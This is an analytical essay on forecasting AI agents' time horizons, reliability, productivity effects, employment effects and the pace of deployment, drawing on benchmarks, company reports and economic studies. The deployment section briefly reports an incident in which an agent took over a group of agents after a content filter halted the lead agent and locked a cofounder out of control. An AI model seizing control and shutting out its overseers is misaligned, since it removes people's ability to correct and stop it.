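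The 2-minute figure is probably a poor extrapolation. If difficulty for AI is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, as Fithian found, the success rate at 2 minutes may have been closer to 80% than to 95%, and the true 95% horizon may have been even shorter. Faulty tasks also matter much more at high success rates. If one task in 20 has a broken scoring rule, no model can legitimately score above 95%.

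These figures also come from a task set that METR replaced in January 2026. The same calculation for the Mythos preview, whose horizons are 16 hours at 50% and 3 hours 6 minutes at 80%, gives a 95% horizon of about 29 minutes. That is a big improvement, though the slope is uncertain because 16 hours is METR's measurement ceiling.

Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that a chart with a 50% bar doesn't address reliable performance at all. He is right that it can't show whether a model is dependable. But a model that fails half the time can still save work if failures are easy to spot. Suppose a task takes a person T hours, writing the instructions and checking the result take C hours, and the person redoes every failure from scratch. Delegating saves time on average when:

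C < p × T

If an AI has a 50% chance of completing a four-hour task, checking its work must take less than two hours for delegation to save time on average. A programmer with good automatic tests might need 20 minutes to check the work, while a lawyer who has to read every cited case might need three hours. This calculation leaves out errors that the check misses, which can cost far more than the task was worth.

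### Errors over many steps

An error in any step of a long job can spoil the result. If an agent gets each step right 98% of the time and its errors are independent, its chance of completing 50 steps without an error is 0.98^50, or 36%. To have a 95% chance, it would need to get each step right about 99.9% of the time.

Checking helps a lot. Suppose a check catches a share c of the errors and the agent then gets one more try at that step. The success rate per step becomes:

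0.98 + 0.02 × c × 0.98

If the check catches half the errors, the agent completes all 50 steps 60% of the time. This rises to 89% if the check catches 90% of errors, and to 98% if it catches all of them. Improving the check can therefore help with a long job as much as improving the model. This may be partly why agents got good at programming first, since programmers already had automatic tests.

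Retries work less well in practice than the formula implies, because an agent that misunderstood an instruction will often misunderstand it again. Some mistakes, such as a payment to the wrong account, also can't be undone.

The ShellBench benchmark measures consistency by running each task three times under identical conditions. The tasks are multi-step personal errands in a simulated setting with emails, calendars, receipts, outdated information and phishing attempts. UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts* reports that even the top model, GPT-6 Astra, passed all three runs on fewer than half the tasks.

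An average success rate doesn't show whether a model fails on the same tasks each time or at random. If each task is run three times, a model that passes 75% of all attempts would pass all three runs on 75% of the tasks if it always failed the same ones, but on only 42% if its failures were random. Predictable failures are much easier to manage, because the user learns which tasks to do themselves.

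ShellBench also shows that an answer can look right and still be unusable. Of the attempts that produced a broadly correct result, about 10% broke at least one safety requirement. In one task, agents recommended duplicate or incorrect bill payments 40.3% of the time, and in another they overlooked a school pick-up 79.5% of the time. ShellBench didn't test the companies' own consumer products, which may do better.

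### Success rates inside OpenAI and Google

Better evidence on real work comes from AI companies that have counted how often agents complete requests from the companies' own researchers. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, from November 2026, estimates that between March and October the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks judged to take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks judged to take four to eight hours.

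The rates vary even more by kind of work. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives the August to October figures for communication, analysis and infrastructure. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) gives the figures for technical questions and training environments.

| Kind of work at OpenAI | Estimated success rate |
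|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building training and evaluation environments | 29% |
| Writing code for inference and serving | 25% |

Some of these categories are broader than others, and monitoring jobs may be shorter than coding jobs. Still, the low rates for several kinds of coding are surprising because models do so well on coding benchmarks. Code that serves a model to millions of users has to work with a large existing system, and a small mistake can slow that system down or break it.

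OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), an earlier report from September, describes how the company estimated success. An AI classifier judged whether each task that researchers had given to agents had succeeded. OpenAI left out tasks with uncertain outcomes, along with data points based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users.

OpenAI's own software graded its agents, and only on tasks with a clear outcome. Those tasks are probably easier for agents than the ones left out, so the success rates are probably too high for research work as a whole. The September figures also counted a task as a success even when a person had stepped in, whereas the November report describes tasks that agents complete on their own. OpenAI revised its method between the two reports, so a forecaster can't reliably combine their figures into one trend.

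Google DeepMind published a similar chart when it released Gemini 4 Argon. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam reads it as showing 80% success on tasks that take about nine minutes. The chart covers only one period, so it doesn't show a trend.

### Whether real horizons are minutes long

Ramez Naam, a technology writer, uses these figures to argue that the well-known charts of AI progress are badly misleading about real work. He puts OpenAI's 80% horizon on real work at 16 minutes, after adjusting it upward for ambiguous or unsolvable requests and for faults in the agents' tools. He then estimates test horizons from the Epoch Capabilities Index, using the ratio of five points per doubling. His estimates are about nine hours for OpenAI, 33 times its horizon on real work, and about six hours for Google, 41 times its horizon on real work.

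A constant 33-fold gap would only delay a forecast by about five doublings, or 20 months if the horizon doubles every four months. Naam's more important claim is that the gap keeps growing, which would lengthen the delay every year. He bases this on OpenAI's real 80% horizon, which rose much more slowly between June and October than the test trend implied.

According to Newsroom America, OpenAI reported that its models do worse on tasks from employees than on the easier, more checkable tasks in METR's original set. People disagree about why the models do worse.

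One possible reason is that some requests are unclear or impossible, so no worker could complete them. Such requests can greatly shorten the measured 80% horizon. A logistic curve through OpenAI's two October rates, each placed at the geometric midpoint of its range, gives a 50% horizon of 133 minutes and an 80% horizon of 16 minutes. If 15% of the requests were impossible, the same rates would imply an 80% horizon of 34 minutes on the rest, about twice as long. Naam has already adjusted for this, but his figure depends on the share of bad requests, which nobody knows.

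Whether to remove those failures depends on what the forecast is for. A good employee asks about an impossible request before spending the afternoon on it. An agent that doesn't ask has a real weakness, and a forecast of useful work should count it.

The human times also differ, since OpenAI's estimates are presumably for researchers who already know their projects, unlike METR's testers. Naam notes that an expert could be up to ten times faster than METR's timings. If the full factor applied, the gaps would shrink from 33 and 41 to about three and four. That would explain most of the discrepancy, but it wouldn't help a company whose staff are already experts, because the job it wants to hand over still takes its own people minutes.

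Changes in what researchers delegate could bias the trend in either direction. As models improve, staff may hand over harder tasks of the same length, which would hide some of the progress. They may also learn which tasks agents do well and delegate more of those. OpenAI warns that such changes may explain part of the improvement, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026). If requests were split equally between monitoring training runs and writing inference code, the overall success rate would be 52%. If 70% were for monitoring, it would be 63% without any improvement in the model.

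OpenAI's rising success rates are the best evidence against a rapidly widening gap. The same two-point fit gives a 50% horizon of 51 minutes in March and 133 minutes in October. The horizon therefore doubled about every five months, a little slower than the four months usually given for METR's tests. At those rates, the gap at 50% would have grown by about a quarter over the seven months.

The fit gives an 80% horizon of 13 minutes in March and 16 in October, which looks like Naam's slow growth. But this result is very sensitive to small changes in the data. If March's success rate on the longer tasks had been 12% instead of 13%, the March horizon would be 17 minutes, and there would have been no growth by October. If it had been 14%, the March horizon would be 9 minutes, and it would have nearly doubled by October. Naam's own estimate should be less sensitive, because OpenAI's charts cover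 more task lengths than these two. But four months of data from one company is very little evidence for a trend that is supposed to last until 2030.

The two-point curve also flattened, its slope falling from 1.0 to 0.66. This would happen if many of the remaining failures had little to do with task length, for example because the instructions were unclear or a tool broke. Longer horizons wouldn't fix those failures, so Naam could be right that the 80% horizon will grow slowly while the 50% horizon keeps growing quickly.

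Naam's case is convincing on the level but much weaker on the growth rate. A forecaster who assumes that a test horizon applies to ordinary work will overestimate the horizon there by a factor of ten or more. Still, agents with a 16-minute horizon can be useful. Infobae reports that 27 of 28 OpenAI researchers preferred working with the latest internal model to working with a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024.

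### Work that needs judgement

All these success rates depend on a person or program being able to judge whether the task succeeded. Witkin quotes METR's own list of how its tasks differ from real ones: automatic scoring leaves less room for open-ended work and value judgements, none of the tasks involves other agents, and very few have a heavy penalty for a single mistake. Lee adds that in real workplaces it may be unclear what needs doing, the goal may change, and people may disagree about whether the result was good.

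METR's November update included tasks of this kind. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers scored. The researchers considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's summary of coverage in MIT Technology Review. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

Models have nevertheless improved at designing evaluations. METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", while models from a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". The bar is presumably lower than "useful", or the two findings would conflict. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. Two verbal grades a year apart are certainly not enough to estimate a doubling time.

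Similarly, OpenAI's researchers told the company that agents lack "research taste" and produce low-quality work that people must review closely before building on it. Most of the ideas behind the company's newest models still came from people. TechRadar notes that work that looks complete can contain mistakes that take substantial effort to correct. A classifier reading the same work might miss those mistakes too, which is another reason to suspect that the published success rates are somewhat high.

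### Tests on paid work

Two well-known tests of AI on professional work gave very different first results. For GDPval, OpenAI gave models the files and a clear brief for a professional task, and experts compared the output with a professional's without knowing which was which. For the Remote Labor Index, the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI gave agents whole freelance projects, and evaluators judged whether a client would accept the result. In autumn 2025, the best model matched or beat the professional in nearly half of the GDPval comparisons, but the best agent completed under 3% of the freelance projects acceptably.

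Those scores are over a year old, too old to use as starting values for 2027, but the difference between them is still useful. A GDPval task comes with a clear brief and the right files, while a freelance project may combine several kinds of file and require a finished product that a client can use. A forecast that AI will "match professionals" could therefore come true years apart on the two tests.

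Partial-credit scores, such as the one OpenAI advertises for Agents' Last Exam, also don't show how many pieces of work a client would have accepted.

### Discounting a test horizon

The size of the discount depends on the kind of task, so a forecaster should choose the kind of task before working through the steps below. The factors are judgements based on the evidence above, most of which comes from software and AI research.

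1. Start from the 80% test horizon. If only a 50% horizon is available, divide it by 5 to 11, the ratios for the Mythos preview and Opus 4.5.
2. For a checkable task with a clear brief, divide by 1 to 10, with 3 as the central value. Such a task resembles METR's, so the main correction is for experts being faster than the people METR timed.
3. For an ordinary request that a colleague might make, divide by 10 to 100 instead, with 30 as the central value. The centre is close to Naam's two ratios. The range allows for the factor of 2.3 by which ErnestScribbler found that errors in the human times could move the horizons, and for uncertainty about bad requests.
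4. If the job needs 95% reliability and nobody will check the result, divide again by 6 to 14. These factors come from the extrapolated ends of the two curves, so they are very rough.
5. For work that depends mainly on judgement, don't use a horizon at all. Forecast a specific result, such as whether METR's researchers will call an AI-designed evaluation useful by a given date.

Naam's figures imply a nine-hour test horizon for late 2026. For clear, checkable tasks, the procedure converts this to an 80% horizon of about three hours of an expert's time. For ordinary requests, it gives 18 minutes, with a range from 5 to 54 minutes. At 95% reliability and without checking, the central figure falls to between one and three minutes.

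Projecting this forward requires a growth rate for real work, which may be lower than the rate for tests. A doubling time of six months, with a range of four to eight, allows for both OpenAI's rising 50% figures and Naam's slower 80% trend. At the six-month rate, the 18 minutes would grow to about six hours between October 2026 and December 2028. The low starting value with the slow rate gives less than an hour, and the high value with the fast rate gives about 80 hours, or two working weeks. The true answer is unlikely to be at either extreme, but the range fairly reflects how little anyone knows about reliability two years ahead.

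OpenAI's figures can test the growth rate much sooner. If the slope of the October curve stays the same and the real horizon doubles every six months, success on four-to-eight-hour tasks should rise from 35% to about 57% by October 2027. Doubling times of four and eight months give 68% and 52%. A result below 50%, using the same method and a similar mix of tasks, would mean a doubling time of about nine months or more, which would be good evidence for Naam's view.

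## Estimating the effect of automating parts of jobs

Even a reliable agent raises a worker's output only to the extent that it shortens the whole job. Economists often treat a job as a bundle of subtasks, an approach that Restrepo (2023) reviews in *Automation*. AI can take over some subtasks, speed up others and leave the rest unchanged. It also adds the subtask of checking its work.

### Output from one job

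Suppose AI affects a share s of a worker's hours. It makes that part of the job k times faster, and checking the results takes a fraction v of the time that part used to take. If the worker uses the time saved to do more of the same job, output rises by this factor:

output multiplier = 1 / (1 − s + s/k + s·v)

The denominator is the time one unit of work now takes, as a share of the old time. The table gives the multiplier for a tenfold speed-up (k = 10).

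| Share of hours affected (s) | No checking (v = 0) | Checking takes 20% of the old time (v = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 2.7 |
| 100% | 10 | 3.3 |

Automating the last subtasks raises output the most. With no time spent checking, raising s from 10% to 20% takes the multiplier from 1.10 to 1.22, while raising it from 90% to 100% takes it from 5.3 to 10. Both steps save the same number of hours, but the second nearly halves the hours that remain. Even an infinitely fast AI that handled 90% of the hours could raise output only tenfold, because the worker would still have to work the other 10%.

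Time spent checking the AI's work also limits the gain. If checking takes 20% of the time the work used to take, output can't rise more than fivefold, even if AI does the work instantly. With 90% of hours affected, halving the checking time raises the output multiplier from 2.7 to 3.6, while doubling the AI's speed raises it only to 3.1.

Failures lower the multiplier further. If the worker has to redo a share f of the AI's work from scratch, the bottom of the fraction grows by s × f. With half the hours affected and 20% checking, a 30% failure rate lowers the multiplier from 1.5 to 1.25. OpenAI's agents failed on between 21% and 75% of requests, depending on the kind of work, so this correction can be large.

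### Evidence from programmers

The share of hours is the hardest input to estimate. Using the share of output that AI produces instead can give a figure that is far too high. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company that set out in June 2025 to double its merged pull requests (sets of code changes submitted for review) per engineer within a year. By April 2026 the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-written.

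Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. Some of that increase might have happened without AI. He et al. therefore compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, then subtracted the change over the same months among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same. Their preferred estimate is that using AI multiplied output by 1.46.

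With k = 10 and v = 0.2, a multiplier of 1.46 corresponds to AI affecting about 45% of hours, though other combinations fit equally well. Putting the 90% figure into the formula would have given a prediction of 2.7. Programmers also spend time in meetings, on design and on reviewing each other's work, so AI can write nearly all the code and still leave much of the job to them.

The size of the gain is uncertain. Two other statistical methods, which compare AI users only with colleagues who hadn't yet adopted AI, gave increases of about 14% and 18%, though the 18% wasn't statistically significant. He and his colleagues think these methods understate an effect that grows with use. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI, and in one version of the analysis it had doubled after nine months. The average gain was about 44% in code repositories created since 2022, but in older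 ones it was only 12% and not clearly different from zero. A bank with decades-old software should probably expect a gain closer to 12%. The company gave its developers unlimited AI tools, and the researchers consider their results an upper bound for the industry.

Review became the bottleneck. The company's pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1 while its reviewers grew by a factor of 1.5, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The company responded by expanding AI review from 19% of pull requests to 84%. The share reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%. Developers didn't reverse a larger share of changes afterwards, which is reassuring, but that measure misses faults that take months to appear. In the formula's terms, the company lowered v partly by checking less, and it may lose some of the time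 it saved to fixing faults later.

Merging a pull request is only one step toward a finished product. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. The study matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. The table gives its estimates for developers who had adopted autocomplete, agents that work alongside a programmer, and agents that work alone.

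| Measure of output | Multiplier |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (packaged versions for users) | 1.3 |

The 2.5 for pull requests is well above He and colleagues' 1.46, possibly in part because a comparison with developers from a year earlier also picks up other changes during that year. The gains were also larger for less active developers, who may be more common on a public website than in a company.

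Release counts could understate the benefit if each release now contains more. But Demirer and colleagues looked at four app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's. The number of new apps has grown in most of them since mid-2025, yet total use of new apps in their first three months hasn't risen in any. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need longer to find them. The study doesn't cover software that companies write for their own use, which could account for much of the benefit.

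A forecast that "AI will double software output by 2028" could thus already be true for commits and far from true for releases.

### From one job to the economy

The best-known early estimate for a whole economy came from Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He multiplied the share of tasks that AI could profitably do within ten years by the average cost saving on those tasks. He judged that about 20% of US tasks were exposed to AI and that automating 23% of those would pay, which made 4.6% of all tasks. Early experiments suggested a saving of 27% on labour, or about 14.4% of total cost. The result was:

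0.046 × 0.144 ≈ 0.0066

That is 0.66% more output from the same labour and capital after ten years. The calculation is close to the multiplier formula, 1 / (1 − s·c), where c is the net saving, 1 − 1/k − v. When s and c are small, the multiplier is roughly 1 + s·c.

Acemoglu's inputs predate capable agents. An updated estimate could assume that AI is now profitable to use on all of the exposed 20% of tasks, and that it saves as much labour on them as it does in software. Shipping 1.3 times as many releases with the same staff cuts the labour per release by 23% (1 − 1/1.3), which would raise the economy's output by about 2.4%. Measuring software output in commits instead gives a labour saving of 64% and a gain of about 6.8%. The 23% saving is lower than Acemoglu's 27%, so the lower estimate exceeds his only because it assumes AI is used on more tasks. Programming is the most advanced use of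 AI, so both savings may be too high for other work, but better agents could also add tasks that Acemoglu didn't count as exposed.

This method adds up tasks as if each were separate. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), the Stanford economist Charles Jones treats them as links in a chain, where the weakest link limits the output. He gives the example of computers that invert matrices almost instantly while people still decide which matrix to invert. In his view, growth speeds up greatly only after AI has taken over the vast majority of these weak links.

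How tightly the links depend on each other is measurable. The elasticity of substitution is zero when two inputs are useful only in fixed proportions, like cars and steering wheels, and it is higher when more of one can make up for a shortage of the other. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of 0.25 between AI's output and the human effort at the next stage, which is low. As an illustration, suppose code (C) and human review (R) both start at 1 and matter equally. With an elasticity of 0.25, the exponent is (0.25 − 1) / 0.25, or −3, and output is:

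Y = (0.5 × C^−3 + 0.5 × R^−3)^(−1/3)

If review stays at 1, quadrupling the code raises output by 25%, and an infinite amount of code raises it by 26%. The job formula would give a much larger gain, because in that formula workers move their spare hours to the remaining subtasks. A programmer who spends less time writing code can spend more time reviewing it, which also raises R.

*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) studies what happens when workers refocus like this. It uses an O-ring model, named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In this model the qualities of the tasks multiply, so one bad task can ruin the product. If a product takes ten tasks, each done at 90% quality, overall quality is 0.9^10, or 35%. If machines then do nine of the tasks perfectly, overall quality rises to 90%, and a small improvement in the last task is worth 2.6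 times as much as before. The worker can also spend the whole day on that task.

Partial automation can raise workers' pay, and an index that only adds up a job's exposed tasks will overstate how many jobs disappear. Gans and Goldfarb find that firms may need to automate several tasks together, even if AI improves smoothly, so a forecaster should allow for a job changing suddenly after years of little apparent change.

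The usual reply to weak-link models is that firms can reorganise their work instead of keeping the same sequence of steps. Many factories that replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor gained little until they rearranged the floor around many small motors. The company that He and colleagues studied reorganised in a similar way when it moved most code review to AI. That took less than a year, but the company was free to make the change, whereas a hospital can't drop a human step that the law requires.

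The reply seems right about many human steps over a decade or two, but it doesn't give a date. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, use the history of automation in key US sectors to project AI's effects. According to Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, an early version of the paper suggested that output would be 4% higher by 2040. Bayesian Investor (2026), in *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth*, reports that growth rises to 13% a year by 2040 in the fastest scenario, but expects at least 30% because he thinks automation will come sooner. The 4% is a total gain over many years, while the other two figures are annual growth rates, so the disagreement is very large. Much of it is about how soon AI takes over the remaining tasks, which a forecaster has to estimate before using the model.

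### Young workers in exposed jobs

An output multiplier doesn't determine how many people firms employ, because lower prices can bring in more customers. Suppose output per worker rises by a factor m and prices fall in proportion. If customers respond to prices with an elasticity e, employment changes by this factor:

m^(e − 1)

With m = 1.5, employment falls by 18% if e is 0.5 and rises by 22% if e is 1.5. For most services, nobody knows e well enough to forecast whether employment will rise or fall.

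Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used more direct evidence: records from the payroll company ADP on 3.5 to 5 million US workers a month. They found no widespread job losses. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment in the sample rose by about 6% overall and by 4% in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI.

Employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. Dividing 0.89 by 1.10 gives 0.81, so their employment in the exposed occupations was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others. The same gap was 15% in July 2025. Older workers had no comparable gap. Firms mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them, and base pay changed little.

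This age group makes up less than 10% of the sample, and about 57% of its members worked in the more exposed occupations. The shortfall is therefore about 1% of all jobs in the sample. That is serious for people leaving college but barely visible in national totals.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues test several other explanations for the gap and don't claim to have shown that AI caused it. Interest rates rose in 2022, shortly before ChatGPT appeared, but adjusting for them leaves the 18-point difference between the most and least exposed fifths almost unchanged. Adjusting for remote work reduces it only to 15 points. Lambert and Schindler, using online profiles and job advertisements, found that remote work explained much more.

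Education is a stronger alternative explanation. Controlling for the share of college graduates in each occupation halves the difference, to 9 points. The payroll data don't show whether something other than AI hurt graduates, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, or whether AI is replacing the textbook knowledge they bring to a first job. If AI is replacing that knowledge, this adjustment removes part of AI's own effect.

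Exposed occupations had also boomed during the pandemic and then declined, so part of the later fall could be a return to normal. But by November 2022 they were back near their pre-pandemic position relative to other jobs, and they kept losing ground for more than three years. The decline for young workers was also concentrated in occupations where people mainly have AI do tasks rather than help with them. Interest rates and remote work would be unlikely to produce that pattern, so AI probably caused at least part of the gap.

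The gap may be smaller across the country as a whole. Between 2022 and 2024, the difference between the most and least exposed fifths was 13 points in the ADP data but only 2 points in the American Community Survey, a large government survey, with a margin of error that included zero. The two sources give similar results for professional, information and financial services, at 23 and 21 points, and differ mainly on education, health and public administration. The ADP figure is therefore a reasonable guide to private office work but probably too high for the whole economy.

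ADP's data also include few very small firms, where new jobs may be appearing. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) argues that job losses show up before job creation. It compares existing and new firms in US Census data from 1978 onwards, which covers the spread of office computers, and finds that each group of new firms kept about 80% of its initial employment. If AI follows the same pattern, early payroll data will make its effect on jobs look worse than it turns out to be.

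Some economists doubt that AI is a major cause of rising youth unemployment. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* points out that unemployment has risen over three years for young people without degrees as well as for graduates. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because jobs that don't require a degree, such as bank teller and receptionist, can also be highly exposed to AI, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues found declines in exposed occupations that employ few graduates. NPR's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) describes a study of more than 21,000 US firms by the finance company Ramp and the workforce research firm Revelio Labs. At the firms that invested most in AI, entry-level headcount grew by 12% in the two years after adoption. This is evidence against the idea that AI always replaces junior staff, but AI may not have caused the hiring, since growing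 firms can afford both more software and more staff.

### Which effects to put numbers on

A forecast for 2027 to 2030 can give numbers for effects that somebody already measures regularly or that follow from stated inputs. For other effects, it should give at most the direction of change. The ranges below are judgements.

| Effect | What the forecast can state |
|---|---|
| Pull requests per developer at firms that use agents heavily, compared with no AI | A number: about 2 times by the end of 2028, with a range of 1.3 to 2.5 |
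| Gap for workers aged 22 to 25 in exposed jobs, ADP data | A number: about 28% in June 2028, with a range of 15% to 35% |
| US output | A number only with a stated task share and cost saving; otherwise, higher |
| Entry-level hiring in exposed jobs across the US | A direction: lower than in other jobs |
| Pay in exposed jobs | No direction yet |
| Total US employment | Little effect in 2027; no reliable direction by 2030 |

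The estimate for developers assumes that AI affects 65% of their hours by then, up from about 45%, and that checking falls to 15% of the time the affected work used to take. With k = 10, the multiplier is 1.95. Legacy code could keep the multiplier near the bottom of the range.

The 28% extends the recent trend, in which the gap grew by four points in 11 months. It is a forecast of the gap, whatever its cause. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a dashboard that tracks employment by age and AI exposure every month, which could be used to resolve the forecast. The resolution criterion has to specify the exact measure, because Brynjolfsson and colleagues have changed their headline figure. Their earlier edition reported a 13% decline for July 2025, using a model that adjusted for shocks to individual firms. The simpler measure they now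 prefer gives 15% for the same month.

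## Estimating how fast agents are deployed

A firm can successfully test an agent in an afternoon and still take a year to make it part of routine work. A deployment forecast has to estimate that delay for each kind of work, then check the estimate against data on how many firms use AI and how much they pay for it.

### What stands between a working agent and routine use

The first obstacle is integration. An agent that handles invoices needs access to the accounting software, the supplier list and the approval rules, which are often in separate systems. Goldman Sachs surveyed 2,473 small US businesses that had been through its training programme. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports that 86% of them used AI in August 2026, but only 15% had fully integrated it into their core operations. The Tribune's *AI adoption rises sharply among US small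 businesses* (2026) adds that 18% of the AI users had agents, while 86% used chatbots.

The firm also has to decide what the agent may do. In one case, which thezvi relays from a company's cofounder, a security question triggered the content filter on a group's lead agent, which stopped working. Another agent, running on Astra 6.2, then took over the group and locked the other cofounder out of his main way of controlling it. A firm can limit this risk by requiring a person to approve each important action, but every approval takes some of the time the agent was supposed to save.

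Someone also has to pay for an agent's mistakes. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal made the airline compensate a passenger after its website chatbot gave him wrong information about bereavement fares. An agent that can issue refunds or sign contracts could cost its owner far more.

Staff then have to learn which jobs to hand over and how to check the results. In the Goldman Sachs survey, 77% of owners said more training and resources would help, and 74% of those using AI had no formal policy on how employees should use it.

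### Cost per completed task

An agent also has to cost less than the person who would otherwise do the job. *The Headless Firm* (2026) defines the cost of an agent's task as the computing it uses plus the expected cost of its errors. Adding the human time for checking and redoing work gives:

cost = c + w·t + (1 − p)·w·T + q·L

Here c is the price of computing, w is the hourly wage, t is the hours spent checking, p is the success rate and T is the hours the task takes a person. The last term is the chance q that an error goes undetected, times the loss L it causes.

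Suppose a person paid $60 an hour takes four hours to do a task, for a total of $240. An agent uses $5 of computing, and a person spends an hour checking its work, which adds $60. The agent fails 40% of the time, and having a person redo the failed tasks adds $96 on average. A 1% chance of a $5,000 mistake adds another $50 on average. The total is $211, a saving of 12%. Free computing would save only another $5, while a success rate of 80% would save another $48. But if computing cost $50, the total would be $256, and the firm would do better to give the task to a person.

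Redwood Research combines capability and cost in an "affordable" time horizon, the length of the longest task that a model has a better-than-even chance of completing within a set fraction of the human cost, from 1/4 down to 1/32. As tasks get longer, models pass fewer of them, but the ones they pass are more likely to be affordable. A forecast based only on success rates can therefore miss that an agent does some short tasks well but too expensively.

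Researchers disagree about whether the price of a completed task is falling. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) calculated the cost of running each model on a benchmark by multiplying the number of tokens it used (the pieces of text that developers charge for) by the price per token at the time. Among the models that offered the best scores for the money, the price of a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year between April 2024 and November 2025. Over the same period, the cost of running the newest top models rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, because they were bigger and reasoned for longer. A firm that always wants the best model may therefore pay more than it did, even though last year's quality has become much cheaper.

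Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* uses the first trend to answer the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord. Ord worries that a developer has to pay for inference every time a model is used, whereas it can spread the cost of training over many users. Epoch AI agrees, but argues that the burden may not last because the cost of reaching any given capability falls quickly.

Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, instead estimated prices across the whole market, adjusting for each model's capability. The price per token fell by about 40% a year from January 2025 to July 2026, but didn't fall in the last seven months. Zhu found no clear trend in the price per completed task. One estimate was a rise of about 36% a year, with an interval from a 46% fall to a more than fourfold increase. An earlier version of the paper reported a decline in the price per task, but Zhu withdrew that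 finding.

Zhu's result doesn't show that the price per task is flat. Zhu had to apply token counts measured in summer 2026 to every earlier month, so the data could not show any change in how many tokens a model used. The counts also covered only 14 of the 87 models that Emberson and Roodman of Epoch AI had identified as the cheapest way to reach some level of performance. Emberson and Roodman estimate that the cost of a given level of performance has fallen about thirteenfold a year since 2023.

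There is good evidence that c falls rapidly for benchmark tasks when quality is held fixed and the buyer picks the cheapest suitable model. Nobody has comparable evidence for the jobs that firms buy. A forecaster can let c fall by a factor of five a year for a fixed task, but shouldn't apply that rate to the other terms, since wages don't fall with the price of computing.

### How many firms use AI

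The US Census Bureau has the best regular series on AI use by businesses. It surveys about 200,000 businesses every two weeks, and each business answers every 12 weeks. Until autumn 2025 it asked whether a business had used AI in "producing goods or services" during the previous two weeks. In November it changed the wording to "any of its business functions". According to the St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms*, the measured rate rose from about 10% to 17%, mainly because firms could now count uses such as marketing and administration.

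On the new question, the rate rose from 17.3% in mid-November 2025 to 21.8% in late July 2026 and 24.6% in early October, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a consultant's table of the Census results. An executive order then led the Bureau to change the wording again, to "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)" (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). The next two readings were 24.2% and 25.0%. The new wording may have caused the small dip, but the rate had moved by more than that between earlier surveys.

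Other surveys give very different answers because they ask about different things.

| Survey | What counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau, early October 2026 (Kent Applied) | The business used AI in any function in the last two weeks | 24.6% of US businesses with employees |
| Ramp, September 2026 (St. Louis Fed) | The business paid an AI company | More than half of the businesses covered |
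| McKinsey, May to June 2026 | The firm is scaling agents | 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion |
| Goldman Sachs, August 2026 (The Tribune) | The business uses AI | 86% of the programme's former participants |
| Survey of individuals, November 2025 (Distribution Strategy Group) | The person uses generative AI for work | About 41% |
| Survey of executives, November 2025 (Distribution Strategy Group) | The company has adopted AI | 78% of the US labour force works at one |

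The figure from Ramp, a finance company, comes from firms' spending records, so it misses free tools and AI features inside other software. It may also overstate national use if the firms that share their spending with Ramp are unusually keen on technology.

Weighting firms by employment raises the estimated adoption rate, because large firms adopt AI more often. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026), in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, found that 18% of US firms used AI between November 2025 and January 2026, or 32% when weighted by employment. The 32% includes all workers at those firms, whether or not they used AI themselves, and 57% of adopting firms used it in three or fewer business functions.

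McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* comes closest to measuring agents in routine use. In it, 40% of large firms were scaling agents, up from 27% a year earlier. But the share of firms reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. Firms may need more time to turn savings into profit, or many may be using agents on jobs too small to affect it. IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* gives the figures by function. Across all 1,719 respondents, from both large and small firms, 12% were scaling agents in IT, 11% in knowledge management and 10% in software engineering.

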